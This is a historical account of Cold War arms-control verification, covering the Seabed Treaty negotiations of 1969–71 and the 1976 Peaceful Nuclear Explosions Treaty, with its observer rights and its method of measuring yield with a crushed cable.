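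Article XII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives no government a right to inspect objects in orbit, and this gap has become more important since then. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit, which Moscow denied.

### A Soviet offer to open the seabed

In August 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the ocean floor for peaceful uses. Oceanographers were learning to work at greater depths, and governments worried that someone would put missiles on the seabed. On 18 March 1969 President Nixon told the American delegation at the Geneva disarmament conference to seek discussion of a treaty banning weapons of mass destruction there. The Soviet delegation presented a complete draft the same day.

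According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Soviet draft would have banned every military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast and opened all installations there to other parties on a reciprocal basis. The Soviet drafters took the access rule from Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty.

The United States now wanted less inspection than the Soviet Union did. The US Navy had fixed lines of microphones to the ocean floor to listen for Soviet submarines, and American officials considered them essential to the country's defence. The Soviet draft would have required the United States to give up much more than the Soviet Union. It would have made the microphones illegal, and its rule on access would have let Soviet representatives examine any installation they came across.

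In *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* (April 1969), the two National Security Council staff members told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the key question was whether Washington wanted to be "asking for less inspection than the Russians are prepared to accept". They weighed the embarrassment of doing so against the military's wish to keep the Soviets away from American installations on the seabed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty but, expecting to lose that argument, wanted one that had no inspection clause and banned only fixed weapons. The arms control agency wanted a formal inspection clause and a ban on all nuclear weapons on the seabed.

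The two officials predicted that Moscow would almost certainly agree to drop inspection if Washington asked. This suggests they did not see the Soviet offer as a sign of a new attitude. Moscow was offering to open a place where the Americans had more to disclose than the Soviets did.

### What Washington told its allies

The American draft of 22 May 1969 banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed more than three miles from the coast. Parties could observe one another's activities but had no right of entry. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) explained the draft to American diplomats, who were to pass the arguments on to allied governments.

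The arguments against access were partly legal. No country had a claim on the Moon, but many had claims to parts of the seabed, where companies and scientists were already working. The technical objections were stronger. To enter a deep installation, an observer might need equipment built for it, and preparing a single visit could be slow and expensive. Washington proposed to start with observation and reconsider verification when the parties reviewed the treaty.

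These difficulties were real but only part of the explanation. The telegram assured allies that the ban would not affect "surveillance or deployment of missile submarines", but did not mention that surveillance equipment was also a reason for refusing access, as Keeny and Halperin had told Kissinger.

Washington argued that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be large, elaborate and hard to conceal, and that nobody would break the treaty for one or two weapons. If so, governments could find violations by watching from outside. The Soviet draft's ban on everything military would be much harder to check, because an underwater microphone may look like a scientific instrument until someone examines it closely. The Soviet draft therefore needed more intrusive inspection than the American one, whichever side had more to hide.

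### The compromise of 1969

On 19 August the Soviet Union proposed a narrower draft treaty that banned only weapons of mass destruction, as the Americans wanted. A week later *Seabed Weapons Treaty Hopes*, a news report from Geneva in Papers Past, described the compromise, though neither delegation would give details.

Gerard Smith, the director of the American arms control agency, urged a quick reply. Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, argued that by giving up complete demilitarisation the Soviets had surrendered a strong propaganda advantage and might take it back if Washington hesitated. They had also conceded that nobody would have access to underwater facilities, which was the main thing the Joint Chiefs had wanted. The Soviets had taken five months to drop their own inspection proposal, and they now asked for a "right of verification", whereas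 the American draft had a right of observation.

*Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* told American diplomats at NATO that Washington could accept the word "verify" only if the negotiating record showed that it meant no more than observing without interference. The word must not imply a right to enter installations or oblige a government to disclose activities that the treaty allowed, which would have included the Navy's microphones.

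The other main dispute was over the width of the coastal band the treaty would exempt. Moscow claimed 12 miles of territorial sea and wanted the same figure in the treaty. Washington had proposed three, which would have extended the ban closer to the shore. American officials also feared that accepting 12 miles would weaken their position in separate talks on the law of the sea, where they were prepared to accept 12-mile territorial waters only in exchange for free passage through straits. Smith replied that most allies preferred 12 miles and that both drafts disclaimed any effect on the law of the sea, and Washington accepted the 12-mile limit.

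The width of the band also affects inspection. A state may put whatever it likes on the seabed within 12 miles of its own coast, and the treaty gives other parties no right to check there. American diplomats worried too about Soviet claims to whole seas, such as the White Sea, as internal waters, because the larger these waters were, the further out the 12 miles would begin.

On 7 October 1969 the Soviet and American delegations presented a joint draft. The Soviet delegate explained, according to a United Nations record of the meeting, that nearly all coastal states had territorial waters of 12 miles or less. Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea* summed up the results as a ban on nuclear mines and missile silos on the ocean floor that did not affect submarines armed with missiles.

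| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Treaty signed in 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned on the seabed | All military activity | Fixed weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear ones | Weapons of mass destruction and structures built for them |
| Starting from | 12 miles offshore | 3 miles offshore | 12 miles offshore |
| How others could check | Visits to all installations, by reciprocity | Observation | Observation, then inspection if the parties agree |

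### Objections from states without deep-sea equipment

Few governments in 1969 could find an object on the ocean floor, let alone identify it. Smaller states said that a right to observe was of little use to a country without the equipment, and some wanted the United Nations to play a larger part. Canada and other countries pressed for a fuller procedure. Coastal states also worried that foreign ships would use verification as an excuse to explore the continental shelf, where the coastal state had rights to oil and minerals.

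The two governments revised their draft three times in response. Roshchin gave the American delegate, James Leonard, one of the revised texts on 13 April 1970, and the State Department's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reproduces it in full. The draft's third article allowed a state to check with its own means or with the full or partial help of another party. All participants had to respect the coastal state's rights to the resources of its shelf. The signed treaty also allowed verification through international procedures within the framework of the United Nations, but it created no body to carry this out.

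Even after these changes, El Salvador and Peru voted against the text when the General Assembly approved it by 104 votes to 2 on 7 December 1970, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries claimed 200 miles of sea, so they did not welcome a treaty that began at 12 miles. The treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and entered into force on 18 May 1972.

### From observation to the Security Council

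If a research ship from one party finds a large steel housing on the seabed 100 miles from the nearest coast, and its government suspects the housing is a missile silo, Article III of the Seabed Treaty sets out what that government can do.

1. It may observe the object and the activity around it, as long as it does not interfere.
2. If it still has reasonable doubts, it consults the state responsible.
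3. If the doubts persist, it notifies the other parties. States in the region, and any other party that asks, may join in.
4. The states concerned cooperate on further checks "as may be agreed", including an inspection of the object.
5. If a serious question remains, the government may take it to the United Nations Security Council.

The first step gave governments little that was new, because any ship could already watch what went on in international waters. Washington had insisted that verification go no further than this existing legal right to observe. The step mainly added a promise that parties would answer questions about what others had seen.

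Inspection comes only at the fourth step and requires the suspected state's agreement. The treaty obliges that state to cooperate, but not to accept any particular procedure. If the dispute reached the Security Council, the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto any action, so neither country's installations could be inspected without its consent.

There is an exception for objects that nobody claims. If observers cannot tell who owns a steel housing, their government must ask the states in the region and any other party. If the inquiries do not identify an owner, it may inspect the object and must invite the other states to take part. A state that wanted to keep inspectors away would first have to admit owning the object.

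The Seabed Treaty was a binding commitment, so it counts as an exception to Moscow's refusal of inspection, though a much weaker one than the Antarctic Treaty. It is closer to verification by national technical means, since a government could do most of the checking it allows from its own ships and submarines, without boarding anything.

### Were the rights ever used?

By October 2026 nobody had made a visit under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty. Only Americans have stood on the Moon, between 1969 and 1972, and no country has built a station there. Soviet, Chinese, Indian and Japanese spacecraft have landed without crews. Lunar satellites have photographed some of these landers from above without needing anyone's permission.

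The first real use of the treaty's inspection right may depend on the United States and China, which are both parties and both plan bases near the Moon's south pole. They would have to decide what reasonable notice and reciprocity mean in practice, which Goldberg and Morozov left open.

The record of the Seabed Treaty is less clear, because navies seldom announce what they find on the ocean floor. But no government is publicly known to have started a formal consultation under Article III, carried out an inspection or taken a suspected violation to the Security Council. The 1977 review conference concluded that the treaty had proved effective, and those of 1983 and 1989 also judged it favourably. In 1989 the parties agreed not to meet again before 1996, and no fourth review conference appears to have taken place.

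Those conclusions are hard to test. Neither superpower had much reason to put missiles on the seabed when mobile submarines could carry them, so the treaty may have banned something that nobody wanted to do. If so, the treaty would have been easy to keep with or without verification. Nobody has found out how Moscow or Washington would have answered a request to inspect.

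## How Moscow came to accept American observers at peaceful nuclear explosions, 1974 to 1976

The treaties on the Moon and the seabed covered places where neither superpower had a base to hide, but the next agreement concerned a working programme inside the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers were setting off nuclear charges to open up gas fields and hollow out underground stores, and they hoped to dig a canal the same way. In 1976 Moscow agreed to let Americans attend the largest of these explosions and measure them.

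### The gap in the threshold treaty

By early 1974 Moscow was calling for a ban on all nuclear tests. Washington refused, partly because it doubted it could verify one and partly to keep checking that its weapons worked. In March Gromyko and Kissinger, by then secretary of state, agreed to seek a limit on the size of underground tests, the only kind the 1963 treaty still allowed. An American delegation under Walter Stoessel, the ambassador in Moscow, began talks there in May. Ifft, who was Stoessel's deputy, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the delegates expected a few days of technical discussion and stayed for five weeks.

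Nixon and Brezhnev signed the threshold treaty on 3 July 1974. From 31 March 1976 neither country would test a weapon of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above that level in the years before the limit took effect. Each side would check the other with distant seismometers and would have no right to visit its test sites. Because the same explosion gives a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others, the two governments also promised to exchange geological data on their test sites and the yields of some past tests.

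Peaceful nuclear explosions did not fit this arrangement. They use the same kind of device as a weapon test, so if the limit did not apply to them, a government could test a 500-kiloton warhead at a gas field and claim it was an engineering project. They also take place far from the test sites, in rock that the other side knows little about. Soviet diplomats had insisted at the 1959 Antarctic conference that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test, and the Americans were now using that argument against them.

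The negotiators could not write one set of rules for both weapons tests and peaceful explosions. Late one night in June, Ifft and a colleague, Norman Terrell, discussed the problem with Timerbaev, the Soviet diplomat who had found the way around the Euratom dispute seven years earlier. They agreed to recommend two treaties, though none of them had instructions to. The two Americans went straight to Ambassador Stoessel's residence, where he approved the idea. Washington and Moscow then accepted it. Article III of the threshold treaty therefore leaves peaceful explosions to a separate agreement.

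### One programme growing, one nearly over

The Americans had almost given up on peaceful explosions by then. Their Plowshare programme had carried out 27 between 1961 and 1973, the largest with a yield of 105 kilotons. Planners had considered blasting a canal across Nicaragua and a harbour out of the Alaskan coast. The last experiments, in Colorado, were meant to free natural gas from rock. According to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House fact sheet of 1976, American researchers had found no use that looked both feasible and economic, and the government had no plans for more experiments.

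The Soviet programme began in 1965 and included 124 explosions. Engineers used them to stimulate oil and gas fields, make storage caverns, put out burning wells and send seismic waves deep into the crust. The most ambitious project was the Pechora-Kama canal, part of a plan to divert water from rivers that flowed north to the Arctic into the Volga and on to Central Asia. In 1971 engineers in the Perm region fired three 15-kiloton charges together to see how a row of explosions would dig a channel.

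The canal also raised a legal difficulty. Unlike a contained explosion, which keeps its debris underground, an excavation explosion throws earth and some radioactivity into the air. The 1963 treaty forbids any explosion whose debris crosses the country's borders, and American studies found that an excavation programme of any size would inevitably send debris across them. Igor Morokhov, who ran the Soviet programme and led the Soviet delegation, maintained that there would be no radioactive hazard.

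### Brezhnev's invitation

At the Moscow summit in late June 1974, Brezhnev himself offered to admit American observers to peaceful nuclear explosions. Kissinger had proposed that there should be none until the two governments agreed on rules for them, and Brezhnev asked why the Soviet Union should not be permitted to carry them out. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he suggested that Moscow would "notify the American side and invite observers" for each one, and Gromyko said this should work both ways. Brezhnev mentioned joining two rivers and reaching copper deposits as uses for the explosions.

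Khrushchev had offered inspections in 1962 in return for a ban on explosions, whereas Brezhnev was offering observers so that explosions could continue. He did not say what the observers would be allowed to do.

Kissinger pursued this with Gromyko on the evening of 1 July. Gromyko wanted the threshold treaty to promise only energetic efforts to reach the second agreement. He feared that if the talks dragged on, the first treaty would keep Moscow from carrying out its projects. Kissinger answered that the Senate would not ratify a treaty with such a loophole. He said that either the two agreements would have to take effect together, or there could be no peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons until the second was ready.

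Gromyko thought his offer of observers had met the objection, but it had not. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that evening, Kissinger asked what would happen if the two sides failed to agree on the observers' duties, and Gromyko replied that the Soviet Union would be free to go ahead. Kissinger pointed out that Moscow could then escape the limit simply by refusing to agree. He added that, for all he knew, the Soviets might put the American inspector in a dacha in the Crimea.

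He also suggested that each side supply the device for the other's explosions, adding that he was serious but did not expect Gromyko to accept. Soviet weapon designers could not have learned anything about their own work by exploding an American device. Gromyko did not take up the idea.

Neither Kissinger nor Gromyko knew exactly how much was at stake. Kissinger first said that the Soviets had carried out six peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons in the previous three years, and later said four. According to Russian figures published since, the largest explosion in the whole programme was about 140 kilotons. If those figures are right, the Americans were overestimating Soviet yields. Kissinger himself thought this possible, and told Gromyko that estimates away from the test sites could be off by a factor of two or three.

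They settled on wording that committed both governments to conclude the second agreement "at the earliest possible time", with no formal condition attached. Kissinger made clear that Washington would still withhold ratification until the second agreement was concluded. Gromyko asked what use the first agreement was in that case, but accepted the text.

### Washington's instructions

Some American agencies did not want to accommodate large peaceful explosions at all. India had described the device it exploded in May 1974 as peaceful, and a treaty that treated such explosions as normal might help the next country make the same claim. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, Kissinger told the officials who prepared arms control policy that they could not go back on Nixon's agreement with Brezhnev to examine whether on-site inspection could distinguish a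 large peaceful explosion from a weapon test. He said the experts might conclude that it could not, but they could not simply declare the whole subject undesirable.

The delegation's orders, dated the day the talks opened, take the same approach. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 273* (1974) set three requirements. Peaceful explosions must not yield weapons benefits that the threshold treaty ruled out, Washington must be able to verify this, and the agreement must respect existing treaties, especially that of 1963. Stoessel was to draw out Soviet ideas before giving his own, and to ask what rights and functions observers would have. He was not to discuss the effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

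### "Representatives" instead of observers

The talks began in Moscow on 7 October 1974. Over lunch that day Morokhov told Stoessel that the American programme was "frozen" and that Washington would regret it. He offered to share Soviet experience, according to the State Department's *Telegram 15157 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, and proposed that the two countries jointly develop the technology and provide explosions to countries without nuclear weapons, a service the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them. Morokhov argued that if the nuclear powers offered it aggressively, no country could use India's excuse for building its own device.

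Within a week the Americans saw what he wanted in return for inspection. Moscow proposed relying mainly on national technical means for explosions below the threshold. For those above it, each side would tell the other the purpose, place, time and yield. Moscow argued that if the United States joined Soviet projects as a partner, its people would see so much that observers would be unnecessary. The State Department's *Telegram 15497 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reports that the Soviet delegates hinted that a cooperation agreement might bring in "representatives", a word their bureaucracy would accept much more easily than "observers".

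The choice between "observer" and "representative" mattered because an observer comes to check on the host, while a representative might come as a guest or a colleague. Soviet scientists had already received American visitors at Vostok as guests and colleagues. But such visitors see only what the host chooses to show them, and they could stay away from an explosion, or be kept away, without anyone breaking a treaty. The Americans wanted rights that did not depend on how well the cooperation was going. The protocol of 1976 used neither word and called the visitors "designated personnel".

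The first round ended on 6 November after sixteen full meetings, with the two delegations far apart. Moscow wanted no limit on the number or yield of peaceful explosions. Its own experts had said that charges below 100 kilotons would be enough for most contained explosions, and groups of charges totalling less than 1,000 kilotons for most excavation. Stoessel's team used the first figure to propose a limit of 100 kilotons for contained explosions, but the Soviets refused to commit to it.

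Stoessel nevertheless thought an agreement was possible. In the State Department's *Telegram 16952 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he wrote that the Soviet position on verification was not rigid and that Moscow might accept the 150-kiloton threshold for contained explosions. He could not guess what position it would finally take on observers. He also wrote that many of the Soviet delegates were committed to the programme, and that success might depend on involving their political superiors.

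### Morokhov's programme

American officials suspected that Morokhov was negotiating for his own programme rather than for the Politburo. *Threshold Test Ban/Peaceful Nuclear Explosives*, a Ford Library briefing paper for the November 1974 Vladivostok meeting between Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, President Ford, noted that Morokhov had called several of his proposals "personal" and had partly backed down when Stoessel objected to his rejecting observers. Georgy Arbatov, an influential Soviet expert on the United States, thought that some in the Soviet bureaucracy resisted peaceful explosions, and that the leadership would lose interest in them if somebody explained the risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

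The drafters wanted Ford to ask the Soviet leaders to have their delegation concentrate on verification and leave cooperation until later. Morokhov could not have been acting entirely alone, because Brezhnev had personally defended the programme. But Brezhnev had also offered to admit observers without asking for a partnership in return, which suggests that the demand for one came from Morokhov or other officials below Brezhnev.

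In the first round, the Americans had kept the subject of observers out of the full meetings at Soviet request. When the second round began in February 1975, they told Morokhov privately that they could not keep avoiding it. On 14 February Robert Buchheim, Stoessel's new deputy, described what observers might do at a contained explosion. Morokhov said this was of no interest to the Soviet side. But according to the State Department's *Telegram 2091 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1975), he and his colleagues then asked why the Americans needed so much information, how far from the site observers could go, and whether rock samples could come from exploratory holes instead of the one that would hold the charge.

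Morokhov also complained that the observers' proposed functions went beyond verification and would give away technical and commercial information. For three decades Soviet diplomats had objected that inspectors would look for military targets, but Morokhov was protecting an engineering method that he hoped to offer abroad. The negotiators could address his concern by specifying what observers might see and where they might go.

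By spring Georgy Korniyenko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted both governments to announce that the talks were going well. Stoessel reminded him that several issues remained open, according to summaries in the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. In June, as the third round began, American diplomats were also telling the Soviet embassy that Moscow's latest assurances about complying with the 1963 treaty were inadequate.

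### The fight over exceptions

By now the limit itself was a bigger obstacle than verification. Moscow insisted that some projects would need single explosions of more than 150 kilotons, and Washington opposed any exception. An exception also raised a technical problem, because observers could measure the yield of a 400-kiloton explosion but could not tell from the measurement whether the engineers who designed the charge were also learning something about a 400-kiloton warhead.

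At the end of the fourth round, on 31 October 1975, the Soviets made two concessions. *Memorandum From John Marcum of the National Security Council Staff* explains both to Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. Moscow accepted the American method of measuring yield close to the explosion, which used a cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. Marcum put its accuracy at 20 to 30 per cent, far better than that of distant seismometers. Moscow also said that it would need only three explosions a year above 150 kilotons, and that a joint commission could settle how to verify each one. Since the commission would act by agreement, Washington could have blocked any explosion if it was not satisfied with the verification.

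Morokhov went further in private. At a meeting of nuclear suppliers in London, he told John Kelly, an American official, that engineers could dig the whole canal with charges of no more than 150 kilotons each, and that Moscow would not need an exception for at least three years. This made it seem that Moscow was demanding the exception more on principle than out of need.

Marcum saw some chance that Moscow would drop the demand. If it did not, the treaty could rule out exceptions for its first five years and leave the question open afterwards. He considered sending a private note to press the point but worried that the Soviets would read it as a sign of anxiety, or reply that they had made the last concessions and it was now Washington's turn. Time was short, because the threshold treaty's limit would take effect on 31 March 1976 and Congress would not approve one treaty without the other.

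The date passed before the text was finished, so the two governments announced that they would keep their weapon tests below 150 kilotons in the meantime. Washington published its statement a day before Moscow did, but *Pravda* printed the Soviet statement first, on 2 April, and the American one the next day, as though it were a reply. The State Department's *Telegram 5117 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1976) pointed this out to officials at home.

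The negotiators finished the treaty a few days later. Moscow gave up its exceptions and accepted the same 150-kiloton limit for each individual peaceful explosion as for a weapon test. Article III leaves the question of larger explosions to "an appropriate time to be agreed", so the Soviet delegation did not have to renounce them for ever, although allowing one would have required an amendment.

The treaty allows Soviet engineers to fire many charges together, with a total yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as no single charge exceeds 150. These group explosions need observers because only instruments beside the boreholes can show whether each charge is within the limit. If engineers announce ten charges of 100 kilotons each, a distant seismometer may register about 1,000 kilotons, but it would register the same if one charge had a yield of 550 kilotons and the other nine had 50 each.

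The treaty therefore obliges the host to admit observers whenever the planned total exceeds 150 kilotons. Between 100 and 150 kilotons, observers come only if both governments agree that they are needed. Below 100 the treaty makes no provision for them, so Moscow could avoid American visitors by keeping its projects small.

### "Never before permitted on its soil"

Ford signed the treaty in Washington on 28 May 1976 while Brezhnev signed it in Moscow. According to the White House fact sheet, it established on-site observation under an arms control agreement, which the Soviet Union had "never before permitted on its soil". American diplomats had already called this a "singular breakthrough" in a briefing to the NATO allies, recorded in the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. Fred Iklé, the director of the American arms control agency,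 told reporters that the two sides were no longer arguing about whether there should be on-site observation. They had worked out in detail what it would involve, to prevent later disputes.

The claim is accurate if read narrowly. Khrushchev had offered visits to Soviet territory in 1962 but never bound himself to them, and the treaties on Antarctica, the Moon and the seabed all concerned other places. In 1976 Moscow signed a treaty that included a right of access inside the Soviet Union. "Permitted" was too strong, though, since no American had yet visited a site and neither country ratified the treaty until 1990.

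The access was also less reciprocal than it looked. The State Department records Ford as saying that the United States would admit Soviet observers if it carried out such an explosion, but his government had none planned. The usual positions were reversed, because Moscow had an activity it wanted to continue and Washington could require inspection in return without opening anything of its own.

### Objections to the treaty

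At a briefing on the morning of the signing, a reporter asked whether there was no inspection at all below 150 kilotons. Iklé replied that the host would have to supply information about every explosion, in more detail as the yield rose, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Fred Ikle* (1976). For explosions below that threshold, Washington would depend on this information and its own instruments. In his opening remarks, Iklé had argued that the treaty left nobody a reason to cheat. A government could legally test a warhead of up to 150 kilotons at its test site, so it would gain nothing by disguising the test as engineering. This is a good argument for the equal limits, but it does not cover a government that wants to hide how many tests it carries out.

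Another reporter asked why the rule against developing new explosives was in a separate statement when it was central to the treaty. Buchheim explained that someone might claim that developing a device for later engineering use was itself a peaceful purpose. Without the rule, a government could have tested new designs anywhere in the country. The two delegations had found it easier to agree on what did not count as a peaceful application than to define the term.

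The reporters also doubted that the treaties would restrain weapon testing. The administration had asked for $212 million for tests in 1976 and an estimated $256 million for 1977, although the threshold treaty required each side to keep its tests to a minimum. Robert Duff of the government's energy research agency replied that a minimum did not have to mean fewer tests than before.

A more serious objection was that the agreement gave peaceful explosions a legal standing they might not deserve. In 1974 the officials who prepared Ford for Vladivostok had feared that Morokhov's package would encourage a permissive attitude to such explosions without setting a precedent for strict verification. The verification was stricter than they had feared, and the partnership Morokhov wanted was reduced to a general promise to develop cooperation. But each country reserved the right to carry out explosions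 anywhere on its territory outside the test sites, and in other countries that asked for them.

Supporters could reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already promised such services, and that the new treaty limited something Moscow was doing anyway. Whether this helped prevent another test like India's depended on why governments wanted the explosions. Morokhov's offer would have satisfied a government that needed a canal, but not one that wanted to learn how to build the device.

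The most awkward consequence was for a complete test ban, which both governments still named as their goal. Under the 1976 treaty, a peaceful explosion gave a country no military advantage, because it could test an equally large weapon elsewhere. Under a complete ban, any peaceful explosion would give the country conducting it a chance to test weapons that others lacked, and measuring the yield would no longer be enough. The White House fact sheet listed this among the problems the two treaties had left unsolved.

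## What the observers could do under the 1976 treaty

*PNE Treaty* (1976) contains the treaty and its protocol, which sets out the observers' rights and is more than three times as long. In practice, the observers would have been Americans and their hosts Soviet engineers. The observers' rights depended on the planned yield of the explosion, counting all the charges in a group together.

### Up to 100 kilotons: information only

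The host had to give notice of every peaceful explosion, however small, at least 90 days before its engineers began lowering charges into the holes. The notice gave the purpose, the date, the total yield, the type of rock and the location to within four kilometres. Above 50 kilotons, the host also had to give the number of charges, the yield and depth of each, and the intervals between them. Above 75 kilotons, it had to describe the surrounding rock in detail, including its density, strength and water content. Within 90 days after the explosion, it had to report the actual yield, and the other government then had up to a year to ask questions.

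The treaty made an exception for emergencies, which would have covered a burning gas well. The host could then give as little as 30 days' notice, but the explosion could not exceed 100 kilotons.

The State Department told American allies that distant seismometers, together with this information, would show well enough whether any single charge had exceeded 150 kilotons. A host that declared 90 kilotons would have had to exceed that yield by more than two-thirds to break the limit.

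Lamb (1988) reports in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that the State Department later put the uncertainty of distant readings at about a factor of two, even for explosions at the Soviet weapon test sites. On that estimate, a 160-kiloton explosion could give a reading anywhere from 80 to 320 kilotons, so a host that had declared 90 might have gone undetected. But as Iklé had argued, the host had little reason to cheat because it could test weapons legally.

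### From 100 to 150 kilotons: observers by agreement

For explosions above 100 kilotons, the host had to give first notice 180 days ahead instead of 90, and add a large-scale map and the locations of installations connected with the explosion. Observers would attend if both governments, after studying the data, agreed that their presence would help confirm the yield.

At this size the planned yield was close to the limit, and a wrong description of the rock could hide a violation. A host could fire 200 kilotons in soft rock and describe the rock as hard, so that the weaker signal would look like that of a legal explosion. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the negotiators had in mind sites whose unusual features made distant readings unreliable.

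Much of the observers' work was therefore geological. They could examine rock samples from each charge hole and records from any exploratory holes already on the site. Unless they waived the right, they could also watch the host carry out one of four procedures, but the host decided which. For example, it could drill the lowest part of the charge hole or take samples from the wall of the hole at points the observers picked. It could also drill a new hole up to 100 metres away and take the samples there, an option Soviet delegates had asked about during the talks.

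The observers could also watch the engineers lower each charge and fill the hole above it. They could keep the mouth of the hole in view until everyone left for the firing, which made it hard to slip in a second charge.

Even so, the host could decline a visit by not agreeing that it was needed. Observers who did come had no right to measure the yield of an individual explosion with their own instruments. When Washington was seeking on-site measurement of weapon tests in the 1980s, Lamb pointed out that unless the rules for peaceful explosions changed as well, a government could avoid this measurement by calling its weapon test a peaceful explosion of 150 kilotons or less.

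### Above 150 kilotons: a right to measure every charge

The treaty limited each charge to 150 kilotons, so only a group could exceed that total. Charges counted as a group if they went off no more than five seconds apart and could be connected by a chain of straight lines, each no longer than 40 kilometres. If the host fired two 140-kiloton charges one second apart, they formed a 280-kiloton group, and the host had to admit observers. If it fired them ten seconds apart, they counted as separate explosions, and observers could attend only by agreement.

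Distant seismometers cannot separate the charges in a group, so the observers had a right to measure each one. The State Department called this right "unqualified" in its briefing. The observers could also travel along agreed routes to places within ten kilometres of the charges to check that the surroundings fitted the declared purpose.

Hiding an extra charge became a practical way to cheat when a group's total yield exceeded 500 kilotons. Instruments in the declared holes would not measure a charge buried secretly nearby, and distant seismometers might not reveal it either. A hidden 100-kiloton charge would increase the yield of a 200-kiloton group by half, but that of a 900-kiloton group by only a ninth, well within the ordinary error of a distant reading.

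The observers could set up their own network of seismometers around the site of a group explosion with a combined yield between 500 and 1,500 kilotons. Stations on different sides of the group would pick up the waves from each charge at slightly different times, so a hidden charge could show up as an extra source. The observers could choose the number of stations, up to the number of charges plus five, and would place them at agreed sites within 15 kilometres of the charges. The network would be in place 20 days before the engineers began lowering charges and would run until three days after the explosion.

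### How a crushed cable gives the yield

An underground nuclear explosion turns the charge and the nearest rock into a bubble of gas under enormous pressure. The gas drives out a shock wave so strong at first that the surrounding rock behaves like a liquid. In the same rock, a larger explosion drives a faster wave, so the speed of the wave gives the yield.

American engineers had measured this speed since the early 1960s with an electrical cable. The cable hangs in the same hole as the charge, or in one nearby, and runs up to instruments on the surface. As the shock wave moves up through the rock, it crushes the cable from the bottom and short-circuits it at the point the wave has reached. The instruments record the length of the working part from moment to moment as it gets shorter.

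During the treaty negotiations, American instruments tracked the shock wave by making the cable it crushed part of an electrical circuit whose frequency changed as the cable shortened. A version from the late 1970s sends pulses down the cable and times their echoes from the crushed end. According to Lamb, it can locate the wave to within about five centimetres.

To get from the position of the wave to the yield, American scientists used a formula they had fitted to earlier tests:

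R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

Here R is the distance the wave has travelled in metres, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds, and W is the yield in kilotons. After two milliseconds, the wave has travelled 21.0 metres from a 150-kiloton charge and 22.1 metres from a 200-kiloton charge. The distances for a legal charge and a serious violation differ by only about one metre, so the observers had to know exactly where the cable was.

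Some of the protocol's detailed rules helped keep the cable's measurement of yield accurate. The lower end of the cable had to lie at a set distance from the bottom of the canister holding the charge, about 16 metres for a yield of 150 kilotons. A canister could not be longer than ten metres without special agreement, because a long one can produce a cylindrical shock wave instead of a spherical one, and the cable then registers only part of the yield. The host also had to pack the hole near the charge with material at least seven-tenths as dense as the surrounding rock, because in a loosely filled hole gas could shoot upward and crush the cable ahead of the shock wave.

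The method was still uncertain because the formula works only within a short interval, a few milliseconds at most, and for the granite, volcanic rock and similar material in which Americans had tested. In other rocks the wave can behave quite differently, and Soviet engineers set off their peaceful explosions wherever the gas or ore was. This was another reason observers needed rock samples. In the 1980s the State Department claimed an accuracy of 15 per cent in Nevada and 30 per cent at the main Soviet test site, but Lamb notes that some scientists expected larger errors.

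In August 1988 Soviet and American teams tested their measurement methods on an American weapon test in Nevada. The designers had expected about 140 kilotons. According to press reports that Lamb cites, distant seismometers gave about the same figure, but two American cable measurements gave slightly more than 150 and slightly more than 160. Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 and the State Department's accuracy figure was right, two readings that high would occur together only about once in 300 tests. By Timerbaev's account, the head of the Soviet team, Viktor Mikhailov, later gave the yield as 180. If Mikhailov was right, the cable measurements were too low and the seismic estimate was lower still.

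### How the protocol protected the host

Morokhov had worried about technical and commercial secrets, and weapon designers on both sides had more sensitive secrets. The protocol barred observers from having or seeking access "by physical, visual or technical means" to the inside of a canister, to documents describing the design of a charge, or to the equipment that fired it. The rule on documents settled in advance the question about papers that the US Navy had raised over Antarctica. The protocol also barred the host from putting design papers where they would obstruct the observers.

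The observers could not tell whether a canister held a new type of warhead, but they might have noticed signs that somebody was testing one. Lamb reports that American weapon tests of the 1980s had 50 to 250 pipes and cables running up from the charge to measuring equipment. An agreed statement attached to the treaty ruled out test instruments at peaceful explosions, and observers who watched engineers lower a canister could see what was attached to it.

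Under the protocol, observers could not take their own photographs. They told a Soviet photographer what they wanted and watched him take the picture with an instant camera that the Americans had supplied. Each side kept a print. The list of permitted subjects included rock samples, the outside of buildings and the installation of the instruments. The observers could ask for another picture if the first did not show what they wanted.

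The strictest rules concerned electrical equipment, because a cable beside a nuclear charge also picks up an electromagnetic pulse when the charge explodes. According to Lamb, a detailed analysis of this pulse would reveal sensitive information about the design of the device. The observers could have Soviet staff take the measurements with Soviet instruments and give them a copy of the data. To use their own instruments, they had to follow a long procedure.

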